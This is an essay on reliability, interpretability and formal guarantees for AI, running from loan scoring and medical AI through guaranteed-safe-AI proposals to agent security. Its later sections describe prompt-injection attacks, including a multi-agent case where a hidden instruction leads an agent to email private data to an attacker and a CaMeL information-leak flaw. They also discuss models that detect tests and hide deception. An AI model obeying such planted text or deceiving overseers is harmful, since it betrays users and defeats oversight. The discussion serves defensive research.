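Durán treats reliability as a propensity, which concerns what an algorithm would do across a suitable range of cases, including those that have not come up. A guarantee adds most to a track record in these unseen cases. Suppose three of the bank's 10,000 past customers earned more than a million. Their records give almost no evidence about how the network treats such people, whereas a proof that the score never falls as income rises covers all of them. But a network that gives everyone the same score also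 has this property, so the proof is no evidence that the scores are any good. Durán holds that no single indicator settles whether an algorithm is reliable. That seems right for most guarantees but not for a proof of correctness, since a track record adds hardly anything once Lean has accepted a proof of the theorem a mathematician asked about.

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people often want it only as a means to something else, such as justification or non-discrimination. People who call the lack of interpretability "the problem" mistake one possible solution for the problem, and so overlook other solutions. A bank that wants to avoid discriminating can compare approval rates or block the direct effect of sex without reading the model's weights.

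Guarantees are easier to defend once people say what they want an explanation for, because a proof may serve that purpose instead. But a proof won't always be the better choice. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote names two purposes that opacity can undermine in medicine: making sure that a model works for new patients, and helping doctors and machines decide well together. Neither is easy to state as a provable property.

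### The comparison with medicines

Medicine has long relied on treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew its mechanism, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons used to perform drastic mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took clinical trials to show that the theory was false.

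If trials are better evidence than theories, regulators could treat a diagnostic program like a drug, testing it for one specific use and approving it only for that use. They could have allowed hospitals to use the pneumonia model to predict deaths under the usual treatment, but not to decide whom to treat.

The comparison with drug trials has limits, though. A drug trial measures an outcome that everyone recognises, such as survival, and next year's pills will contain the same compound. A program that decides who deserves a loan has no such agreed outcome to measure, and it changes every month when its developers retrain it.

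Some advocates of accurate black boxes call the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice", because patients may die if hospitals choose a less accurate program. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that patients benefit only if doctors use the outputs well, so a prejudice in favour of black boxes could also be lethal. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, finds a compelling case against letting opaque algorithms act alone in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

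### Readable models and reviewable assumptions

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that people usually have to choose between accuracy and interpretability. When the data consist of meaningful variables such as age and income, simple models often do about as well as complicated ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data produced larger gains.

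Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin reports that a much simpler model is equally accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

1. The person is male and aged 18 to 20.
2. The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three earlier offences.
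3. The person has more than three earlier offences.

Anyone can see that this model counts being male against a young defendant, and can object. It also leaves less room for clerical errors than a form with 130 entries. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of such forms contain at least one mistake ($1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$).

Rudin uses "interpretable" broadly enough to bring the two sides closer. Her weakest examples are models whose form only forces the output to rise with one of the inputs. By this standard, a guaranteed monotone score is already slightly interpretable, even if nobody can follow how it combines income with everything else. Such facts about structure can be useful. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who did would know to weigh the charge separately, though not how heavily.

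Scorzato (2024) argues in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* that a plausible assessment of reliability requires interpretability. Infinitely many models fit any set of data and disagree about the next case, so a good success rate supports a prediction only together with assumptions, such as that future cases will resemble past ones. In traditional science these assumptions are relatively few, and people can examine them. For a deep network they include the starting weights and the training data, because nobody knows which details affect the result. Scorzato makes an exception for systems whose answers are checked independently, such as a program that suggests drugs for a laboratory to test.

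This is a serious objection to relying on test results, but it hardly affects the bank's missing arrow, because a person can review the assumptions of that proof in minutes. Scorzato's exception also covers any answer that comes with a certificate. The objection applies to inferring "usually right" from "usually right so far", which the bank still has to do because its guarantees don't cover accuracy.

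### When the doctor and the system disagree

Suppose a doctor and an opaque medical AI recommend different treatments. The doctor could ask a human colleague to defend a recommendation, but can't question the system in the same way. Computational reliabilism suggests following either the doctor or the system, whichever is more reliable. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, objects that which is more reliable may depend on which patients you count. Say the system is right for 92% of all patients and the doctor for 90%, but for patients over 80 the figures are 80% and 88%. If the patient is 85 and has a disease that the system usually diagnoses better than the doctor does, it isn't obvious which comparison to use.

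A guarantee helps settle a disagreement only if it covers the property in dispute. If a proof shows that a system never recommends more than a stated maximum dose, a doctor can stop worrying about an overdose but still has to choose a treatment.

It is not clear that explanations would help. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make doctors and AI more accurate together, and can help doctors justify their decisions. But *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people with AI often did better than people alone. On average, though, they did no better than the stronger of the two alone, and in prediction tasks they did worse. Adding explanations did not reliably improve their performance.

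Ferrario and colleagues respond by applying reliabilism to the doctor and the system as a pair. On their view, a patient is justified in accepting a diagnosis if the doctor and the system, working together in a set way, form a reliable process. This standard is sensible for patients and regulators but less useful to the doctor, because the pair's success can be measured only once the right answers are known.

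The combination of doctor and program also changes whenever developers update the system. Doctors learn from experience when to trust a program, and Hatherley cites research in which updates disrupted these expectations and made people and machines less accurate together for a while. One measure of the disruption is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. If the old version is right in 90 of 100 cases and the new one in 93, but the new one fails in 5 of the original 90, the share is 85/90, or about 94%. The program has improved on average, but a doctor who had learned to rely on it in cases like those five is worse off. If a property holds by construction, users have at least one expectation that stays correct after an update.

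### Causes and justifying reasons

Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes a need that reliability alone does not meet. Someone who asks why their credit card application was rejected wants to know what justifies the decision as well as what caused it. Explaining the cause may not justify the decision. For example, one American health-care program allocated help according to patients' expected medical costs. Its operators could explain exactly how it calculated those costs without showing that cost was a good measure of need.

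This is a problem for Rudin as well as for Durán, because a readable model shows only what produced the decision, and somebody still has to defend the rule. Müller expects this of the people who use the machine, rather than of the machine itself. They should be able to justify their own decisions, and more thoroughly when more is at stake.

Opacity can prevent this in different ways. With what Müller calls shallow opacity, the bank can find out the reasons but the customer can't, so the bank only has to disclose them. With standard opacity, even the experts don't know what the system does, and with deep opacity they couldn't find out. A proof can still be available in the last two cases, and the bank can use it as part of a justification. The bank can answer an accusation by saying "Your sex did not directly affect the score", but that is not a reason for refusing anyone credit.

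### The "criminal" faces

Durán compares reliabilism with transparency using a notorious network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained it on more than 1,850 ID photographs, about 1,120 of people with no convictions and the rest of people who were wanted or convicted. Durán reports that it classified about 95% of the faces correctly, but that figure is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that it had not merely memorised its data.

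Although the classifier does well on technical performance, Durán calls it unreliable because it fails on scientific practice. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the network connects facial traits with established research on crime.

The verdict is right, but it doesn't follow easily from Durán's definition. If the labels on the photographs count as the truth, then most of the outputs were true. The definition excludes the classifier more clearly when we consider a realistic range of cases. About 40% of the people in the photographs were wanted or convicted. In a town of 10,000 people where only 1% are wanted or convicted, a classifier that correctly labels 95% of each group would flag 95 of the 100 people it should and 495 of the 9,900 it shouldn't, so about five out of six accusations would be false.

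Durán thinks transparency does worse, because looking inside would only confirm that the network uses traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curvature of the mouth. This is a little unfair, since inspection could expose a fault. Someone who learned that the curvature of the mouth mattered might ask whether the people without convictions were smiling in their photographs. But even a network without that fault would not justify calling a stranger a criminal.

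Guarantees do not justify the classifier's accusations either. Engineers might prove that slightly brightening a photograph never changes its label, but the accusation would be just as baseless. If the police stopped someone because of the label, an accurate statement about the shape of that person's mouth would explain what caused the stop without justifying it.

### What institutions demand

Some users of opaque systems must give explanations by law, whatever philosophers conclude. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes how a phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case, C-203/22, that such a customer has a right to an explanation under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.

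datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the central phrase of the judgment, which requires an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Handing over the algorithm is not the way to do this, since most people could make nothing of it. The judgment suggests that it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If trade secrets stand in the way, a court or regulator can examine them in private, as Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025* explains.

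The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story invented afterwards, but complying doesn't require interpreting individual weights. The right covers automated decisions, and Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score itself counts as one if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The person affected can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Assessing loan applications is a high-risk use, according to Euronews (2025). The article applies only where other EU law does not already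 provide the same right.

The date from which Article 86 applies is open to dispute. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, it postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. But SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change, and Article 86 is not in the chapter on duties for high-risk systems, so on a literal reading it already applies. A bank could answer that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect, so customers can be sure of this right only from December 2027.

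American law has required reasons for refusing credit for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must give a rejected applicant the main specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for these. The lender can't just report that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary requires lenders to name the factors they actually scored, even if the applicant can't see what a factor, such as the age of a car, has to do with repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why the factor counted against the applicant, so in Müller's terms the applicant is entitled to causes but not to a justification.

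In a 2024 paper on machine learning that assists people or works alongside them, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers for both assurance and explanation. Assurance means documented evidence about the data, the training and the behaviour of the finished model, and it can include formal proofs. Explanations should suit the people who need them. Engineers and accident investigators have to reconstruct what a model did, while a pilot needs information in time to act on it. Where nobody can understand a model's workings well enough, the agency expects further safeguards against the remaining risk. A proof about a collision-avoidance network would therefore count towards assurance, but a pilot might still need to see where the other aircraft is.

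### One refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses Nora a loan. Its network has a guarantee that the score never falls as income rises if nothing else changes. The designers achieved this by allowing no negative weights on any path from income to the score and by using ReLU, which never decreases. To keep the arithmetic simple, say the score is a sum of points:

$$s = 0.8I + 0.5J - 12M - 0.4D,$$

where $I$ is income and $D$ is existing debt, both in thousands of euros, $J$ is months in the current job, and $M$ is the number of missed payments on file. The bank approves scores of 20 or more.

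| Factor | Nora's entry | Nora's points | Average points of applicants who just passed | Nora's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | 24 | 26 | 2 |
| Time in job | 8 months | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Missed payments | 2 | −24 | −6 | 18 |
| Existing debt | €10,000 | −4 | −10 | None |
| Total | | 0 | 22 | |

Nora can conclude from the proof that she wasn't penalized for earning too much, and that the network would also have refused anyone with a lower income and otherwise identical entries. She can't conclude that income mattered at all, because a score that ignored income would have the same guarantee.

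The proof is more useful when combined with the kind of explanation the European court suggested. If the bank reruns Nora's application with an income of €55,000, the score is exactly 20 and she passes. The guarantee means that she also passes at every higher income, whereas a network without it might reject her at €56,000. The bank can also find the lowest passing income efficiently by repeatedly trying the middle of the possible range and discarding half. If it knows that €62,000 would be enough, five runs find the answer in whole thousands, without anyone having to look inside the network.

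The bank would refuse Nora again if she reached €55,000 by changing jobs, because her time in the job would drop to zero, giving her a score of 16. The guarantee would still hold, since it applies only when her income changes and nothing else does.

A lender may choose the reasons for an American notice by comparing the applicant's points with the averages of people who barely passed. For Nora, this puts missed payments first and time in her job second. The proof concerns income, which had little to do with the refusal. The notice is more useful to her because it leads her to check her file, where she finds that both missed payments belong to someone else with the same name. Without them, she scores 24, and the bank's own rule requires it to approve the loan. If only one had been a mistake, she would have scored 12 and still been refused.

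The bank could give exact reasons because the score is a sum, but in most networks the factors interact. If a network refuses only people who have both a short time in their job and a large debt, changing either one would reverse the refusal, so naming one as the main reason is arbitrary. The bank could train a simpler model to imitate the network and use its reasons instead, but Rudin warns that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%. If the law requires the bank to state the factors it actually scored, some of its notices would then be false.

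The bank can avoid this by designing the network so that its score is always a sum of one term per factor, much as Steerling-8B's scores are sums over concepts. Every applicant then gets an exact list of what counted. Nora may still ask why two missed payments, if they really had been hers, should lower her score as much as an income of €30,000 raises it. To answer, the bank would need evidence about how borrowers behave and a defensible view of how much risk to accept.

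## How far do guarantees reach for general-purpose AI?

A loan-scoring model has a fixed list of inputs and one purpose. An assistant built on a large language model accepts any text, and it may respond by sending emails, moving money or writing software. Nobody can yet prove much about how such a model behaves in general, and researchers' explanations of how it works are incomplete. Some researchers therefore propose requiring proofs about what the model does, without explaining how it works.

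### Proofs from a system nobody understands

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and release it from drones. Secure hardware could stop them at every stage by requiring a proof of safety. The design software would release only provably safe designs, and the DNA synthesizer and the drones would not run without a proof.

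The argument for proofs over tests comes from logic. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in every situation the assumptions allow has a proof. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is correct in principle, but the proof may be far too long to use. A machine with only 300 bits of memory has $2^{300}$ states to check, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

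Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anyone to prove much about language models directly, because their workings are too messy. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. A network would learn a task, and AI tools would then turn what it had learned into ordinary code that a verifier can handle. This code could come from interpretability, or the model could write it. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool extracted a Python program for addition from a network that had learned to add. Tegmark's team then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set.

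This plan needs interpretability to succeed. As with the proofs by Gross and colleagues, though, a wrong explanation can't make the final proof false. The plan is hard to scale to large models. Somani replaced parts of a few attention heads with short programs, but nobody has turned a whole language model into readable code.

### One DNA order in three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote, describes a framework for proving that an AI's effects are acceptable without having to explain how the AI works internally. The framework has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which checks that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. In one of the paper's examples,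 a company makes DNA on request and an AI screens the orders to decide which to accept.

The world model has to describe what could happen if the company ships a given sequence. It has to connect the sequence with the molecules a cell would build from it, connect those molecules with disease, and cover what customers might do. The model includes probabilities where experts can estimate them. Otherwise it lists the possibilities, and the proof has to hold for every one.

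For the specification, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, offers a formula that would fit:

$$P\big(\text{for some person } v:\ H_v(\text{AI}) \text{ and not } H_v(\text{nothing})\big) < 10^{-4}.$$

$H_v(\text{AI})$ means that person $v$ comes to harm when the AI is in charge, and $H_v(\text{nothing})$ means that $v$ comes to harm when the AI does nothing. The AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would otherwise have been fine. Someone still has to define $H$ and decide what period the limit covers. If the limit applies to each order separately, a company with 10,000 orders a year could expect almost one harmful order a year. An AI that refuses every order satisfies the formula, so the company also needs to require the AI to accept useful orders.

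Suppose the AI accepts an order for an enzyme. Its proof might show that the enzyme has at most a 0.00003 chance of poisoning someone and that the sequence has at most a 0.00002 chance of ending up in a pathogen. The total risk is at most 0.00005, so the verifier approves and the company ships the order without anyone needing to know how the AI reached its decision.

The proof is only as reliable as the world model it assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple correction for errors in that model. If the model has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong at each step, a proof about $n$ steps justifies a confidence of at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and 1,000 steps, that is about 37%.

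So people need to understand the world model instead of the AI, and should ideally be able to read and audit it. Dalrymple and colleagues think this may be easier, and give the example of chess, whose rules are much simpler than a program that plays it well. But people wrote the rules of chess, while nobody has a complete set of rules for what a new piece of DNA will do in a human body. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a model of human behaviour may not be able to be both readable and accurate, and would settle for a readable one that allows for many possible behaviours. Such a model would allow for a customer combining a harmless DNA fragment with almost anything, so the verifier would have to reject many innocent orders.

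### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols and can't guarantee what happens in the physical world. In 2021 engineers landed the Perseverance rover on Mars after using a verification tool to show that flaws in the lander's own code would not make it fail, but this proof did not cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would have cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

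DNA is harder still. Dickson holds that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require physically simulating the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading team simulated 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need measurements of the body's starting state. When researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes at that rate. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts the gap at "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

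A reply posted alongside Dickson's essay calls this a straw man, because the proposal includes much narrower guarantees, such as a synthesizer that provably can't make certain listed pathogens. That is a fair correction. A program can compare every stretch of an order with a list of dangerous genomes, and someone can prove that it never accepts an order containing a match. This works because the specification describes strings of letters, not harm. But the program won't stop a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list, and such pathogens are a large part of what people fear from AI in biology.

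Dickson also doubts that anyone can define harm exactly. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and a chatbot's developer can't know where its answers will end up. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that "harm" is vague, and that an easily measured substitute may stop tracking real harm once a capable AI optimises for it. They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal target, and that AI can help people write and criticise specifications. This is true, but an assistant trained towards a roughly right target can still be useful, while a proof of safety needs a correct specification, because a verifier will just as readily confirm that a system meets a slightly wrong one. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, arguing that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental limits as well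 as practical ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but keeps it from overstating what is known. Second, any other safety strategy also relies on assumptions about the world, and it is better to write them down. Third, an AI that could carry out elaborate plans against humanity would need an accurate model of the world, so if such an AI is possible, accurate world models are too. The third answer is the least convincing, because the AI's model might exist only in weights that nobody can audit, and because a guarantee has to cover every plan, while an attacker needs only one that works.

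Past engineering offers some support to both sides. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4%. Approximate models can evidently make things very safe. But engineers got a low failure rate, not a proof that any particular bridge would stand. Bridges also don't face opponents who search for loads their designers overlooked.

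Dickson argues that proofs about drones or DNA synthesizers would be worth a great deal of money, so if they were practical, some would already exist. A buyer would also need a way to check that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof, with no faulty part or hidden circuit. Tegmark and Omohundro hope for hardware that detects tampering and erases its own keys, but they list this among the problems still to solve.

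### ARIA's change of plan

The British agency ARIA set out to test these ideas in a £59 million programme. Dalrymple's 2024 programme thesis proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would help experts build a world model and would let another AI act only within proven limits. By 2026 the programme had changed considerably.

| | First thesis, 2024 | Second thesis, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for models, specifications and proofs | One of three strands | Expanded, with the £18 million from machine learning |
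| Machine learning | £18 million to develop AI that can work with the gatekeeper | Cancelled |
| Applications | Physical systems such as electricity grids | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |
| Route to lower risk | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | Making society harder to attack |

ARIA stopped the machine-learning strand in 2025, shortly before applications for the main grant closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, and that the abilities the grant was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway.

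ARIA then dropped a second round of projects on physical systems, but the first-round projects continued. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the aim had been to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. That made sense while high-risk AI might still be kept from the public, a hypothesis ARIA now considers false. The second thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

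Dalrymple favoured a verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. An American military research programme had already produced verified software that held up when experts attacked real systems, including a manned helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding call now invites teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and a separate team will try to break the software.

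ARIA's change doesn't refute its original plan, because ARIA doesn't give a failed attempt to guarantee an AI's effects on the world as a reason for it. Ammann still hopes to reach energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. But ARIA chose software when it needed results sooner, which suggests that guarantees are easier to achieve there. Dalrymple points to the faster feedback in information technology. Software is also easier to specify, since a firewall's specification can refer to packets of data and the program is already an exact formal object. A specification for an electricity grid has to account for weather, ageing cables and customers. Ammann's thesis also lists, as an open problem, how outsiders can know that a proof is about the system they are actually dealing with.

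The guaranteed property has also changed. The gatekeeper was supposed to limit what an AI does, but a proof about a firewall covers only one piece of software. As with the AI-written proofs in Lean, an AI may have written that software and can still behave badly elsewhere. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verifying software but argues that this can't replace work on the safety of AI itself. That seems right, although good firewalls would limit the damage an unsafe AI could do.

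### Keeping strangers' text away from an agent's actions

A narrower guarantee already works for agents, which are language models that can call tools, such as a program that sends emails. Attackers exploit agents through prompt injection: they hide an instruction in a webpage or file in the hope that the agent will obey it as if it came from the user. To prevent this, the user needs a guarantee that text written by strangers cannot influence the agent's choice of actions.

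CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, removes the arrow by using two language models. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a successor that adds static verification, describes the division. A privileged model sees only trusted information, chiefly the user's request, and writes a short program of actions. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call any tools. If the user wants Julie to receive a summary of some job applications, the program is:

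1. Read the applicants' records from the database.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise them.
3. Send the summary to Julie.

One record may contain an instruction to email everything to an outsider. The privileged model never receives that instruction, so the instruction can't add a fourth step. This holds no matter how easily the two models are misled or how little anyone understands them. The instruction can still distort the summary, so CaMeL also labels each piece of data with its source and checks the labels against a policy before every tool call. The policy might forbid sending private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it.

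In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave this task to three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL but with no policies on data. A coordinating agent obtained the records from a database agent and had them summarised. It then pasted the summary into a request asking a messaging agent to send it to Julie. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden order and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker. Each agent's guarantee still held, but this did not guarantee the security of the team as a whole, just as two layers of a normalizing flow can each respect a graph while their combination violates it.

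Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, no such team has the guarantee if it contains at least two agents and one source of untrusted text. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and data, and the receiving planner reads only the instruction. The software that runs the programs rejects any instruction that depends on the output of a tool.

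Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models with 949 attacks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection and 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL. None succeeded against multi-CaMeL, but none succeeded against unprotected GPT-5.5 either. On these tests alone, the true success rate could be as high as 0.4% in both cases. Multi-CaMeL's design gives a reason to expect untried attacks to fail too. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against inferring this for GPT-5.5, because in a large study, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model covered.

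The software that enforces such a separation can have security holes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe one in CaMeL in *The LLMbda Calculus*. In a simplified version, a program sets the variable "rich" to yes, changes it to no if a customer's secret balance is low, and emails a stranger if "rich" is still yes. CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if the program changes it in a step that depends on secret data. When the balance is high, the program doesn't change "rich", so the variable stays unmarked and the email reveals that the balance is high.

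Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents and proved in Lean that it has a form of non-interference, the property that Wurm studied in neural networks. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, their version requires that changing the protected data not change the probability of any result that isn't supposed to depend on it. The theorem doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether a program finishes. It applies to every program in the language, including programs that a language model writes and runs during execution. The proof needs no facts about the model's weights, because it concerns the software around the model.

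### An agent can't act on text it may not use

This protection makes agents less useful. On a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the strongest two. Part of the loss occurs because the privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's output before any output exists. More capable models seem to handle this better.

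The policies on data reduce task completion more. Garby and colleagues tested them on 16 banking tasks, with three attempts at each. CaMeL completed 18 of 48 attempts with each of the two models they tried, about half as many as without the policies. On 21 office-messaging tasks, a different system called TypeGuard completed 15 without its policies and 8 with them, while CaMeL completed 7.

Better models can't recover all of these tasks. In one, the agent has to read a text file and make the payment it describes. The recipient has to come from the file, which a stranger may have written. The agent can pay a genuine bill only if the policy allows payments based on untrusted text, and then it will pay a forged one too.

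Garby and colleagues let the planner declare in advance that it will trust a particular piece of outside data. With this option, their agent completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks replaced the contents of the payment file with a malicious request. Without the option, the agent would have blocked both attacks but could not have done the task. A rule about where text comes from can't distinguish a real bill from a forgery in the same file, so someone has to judge what the bill says or ask the user.

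A user can also accidentally remove the protection. In one task, the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. With the policies off, CaMeL's planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The separation was formally intact because the file added no actions to the program, but whoever wrote the file controlled the agent.

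### The same separation inside one model

In principle, an attention mask can enforce this separation within a single language model. The causal mask prevents tokens from using later text, and a second mask could prevent the tokens of a plan from using a document that came earlier. Suppose the text consists of a request, a document, a plan and a summary of the document, in that order. The combined mask would be:

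| Tokens in the | Can use the request | Can use the document | Can use the plan | Can use the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Yes | No | No | No |
| Document | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Plan | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Training can't undo this mask, just as it can't undo the causal mask, but this mask also has to block indirect routes. If the model plans another action after the summary, and those new tokens can use the summary, information from the document reaches the plan through the summary.

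The document can also affect the plan in two other ways that are easy to miss. Language models use each token's position, so a longer document shifts the plan to later positions and may change it, unless engineers number the two parts separately. And if other software pastes the summary into a later request, the document's content comes back as trusted text, as it did with the three agents. As with CaMeL, a plan that can't use the document also can't follow legitimate instructions in it.

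### Looking for deception inside the model

Besides the threat from the text, the model itself might deceive its users. The separation still helps somewhat. Garby and colleagues prove that even a plan from a fully compromised model can't bypass the checks on its tools, as long as the plan doesn't declare any outside data trustworthy. But a model can tell its user something false without breaking any rule about the flow of information.

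Passing a test is weak evidence that a model isn't deceptive, because the model may detect the test and behave well only until it ends. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that looking inside the model will not reliably detect deception either. The available methods leave part of a model's activity unexplained, and failing to find deceptive reasoning doesn't show that there is none. Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

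The unstable features that Ladner and Althoff found in 2026 support this caution. If a minor rewording can change which features appear, an auditor watching for a feature labelled "deception" could miss it.

Interpretability is more dependable when a separate test can expose its mistakes. If an agent pays the wrong account, engineers can look for the cause inside the model, change what they find, and run the same case again. If their explanation was wrong, the fault will probably still be there. Debugging this way is much easier than proving something about every input, and many developers may find a model they can debug more useful than a narrow theorem. But it works poorly for deception, because debugging starts from a failure that somebody has noticed.

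A proof of honesty might need interpretability too. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that a chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, which avoids having to define harm for every case. Verifying this would require a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes, which they acknowledge is difficult when the model is a black box.
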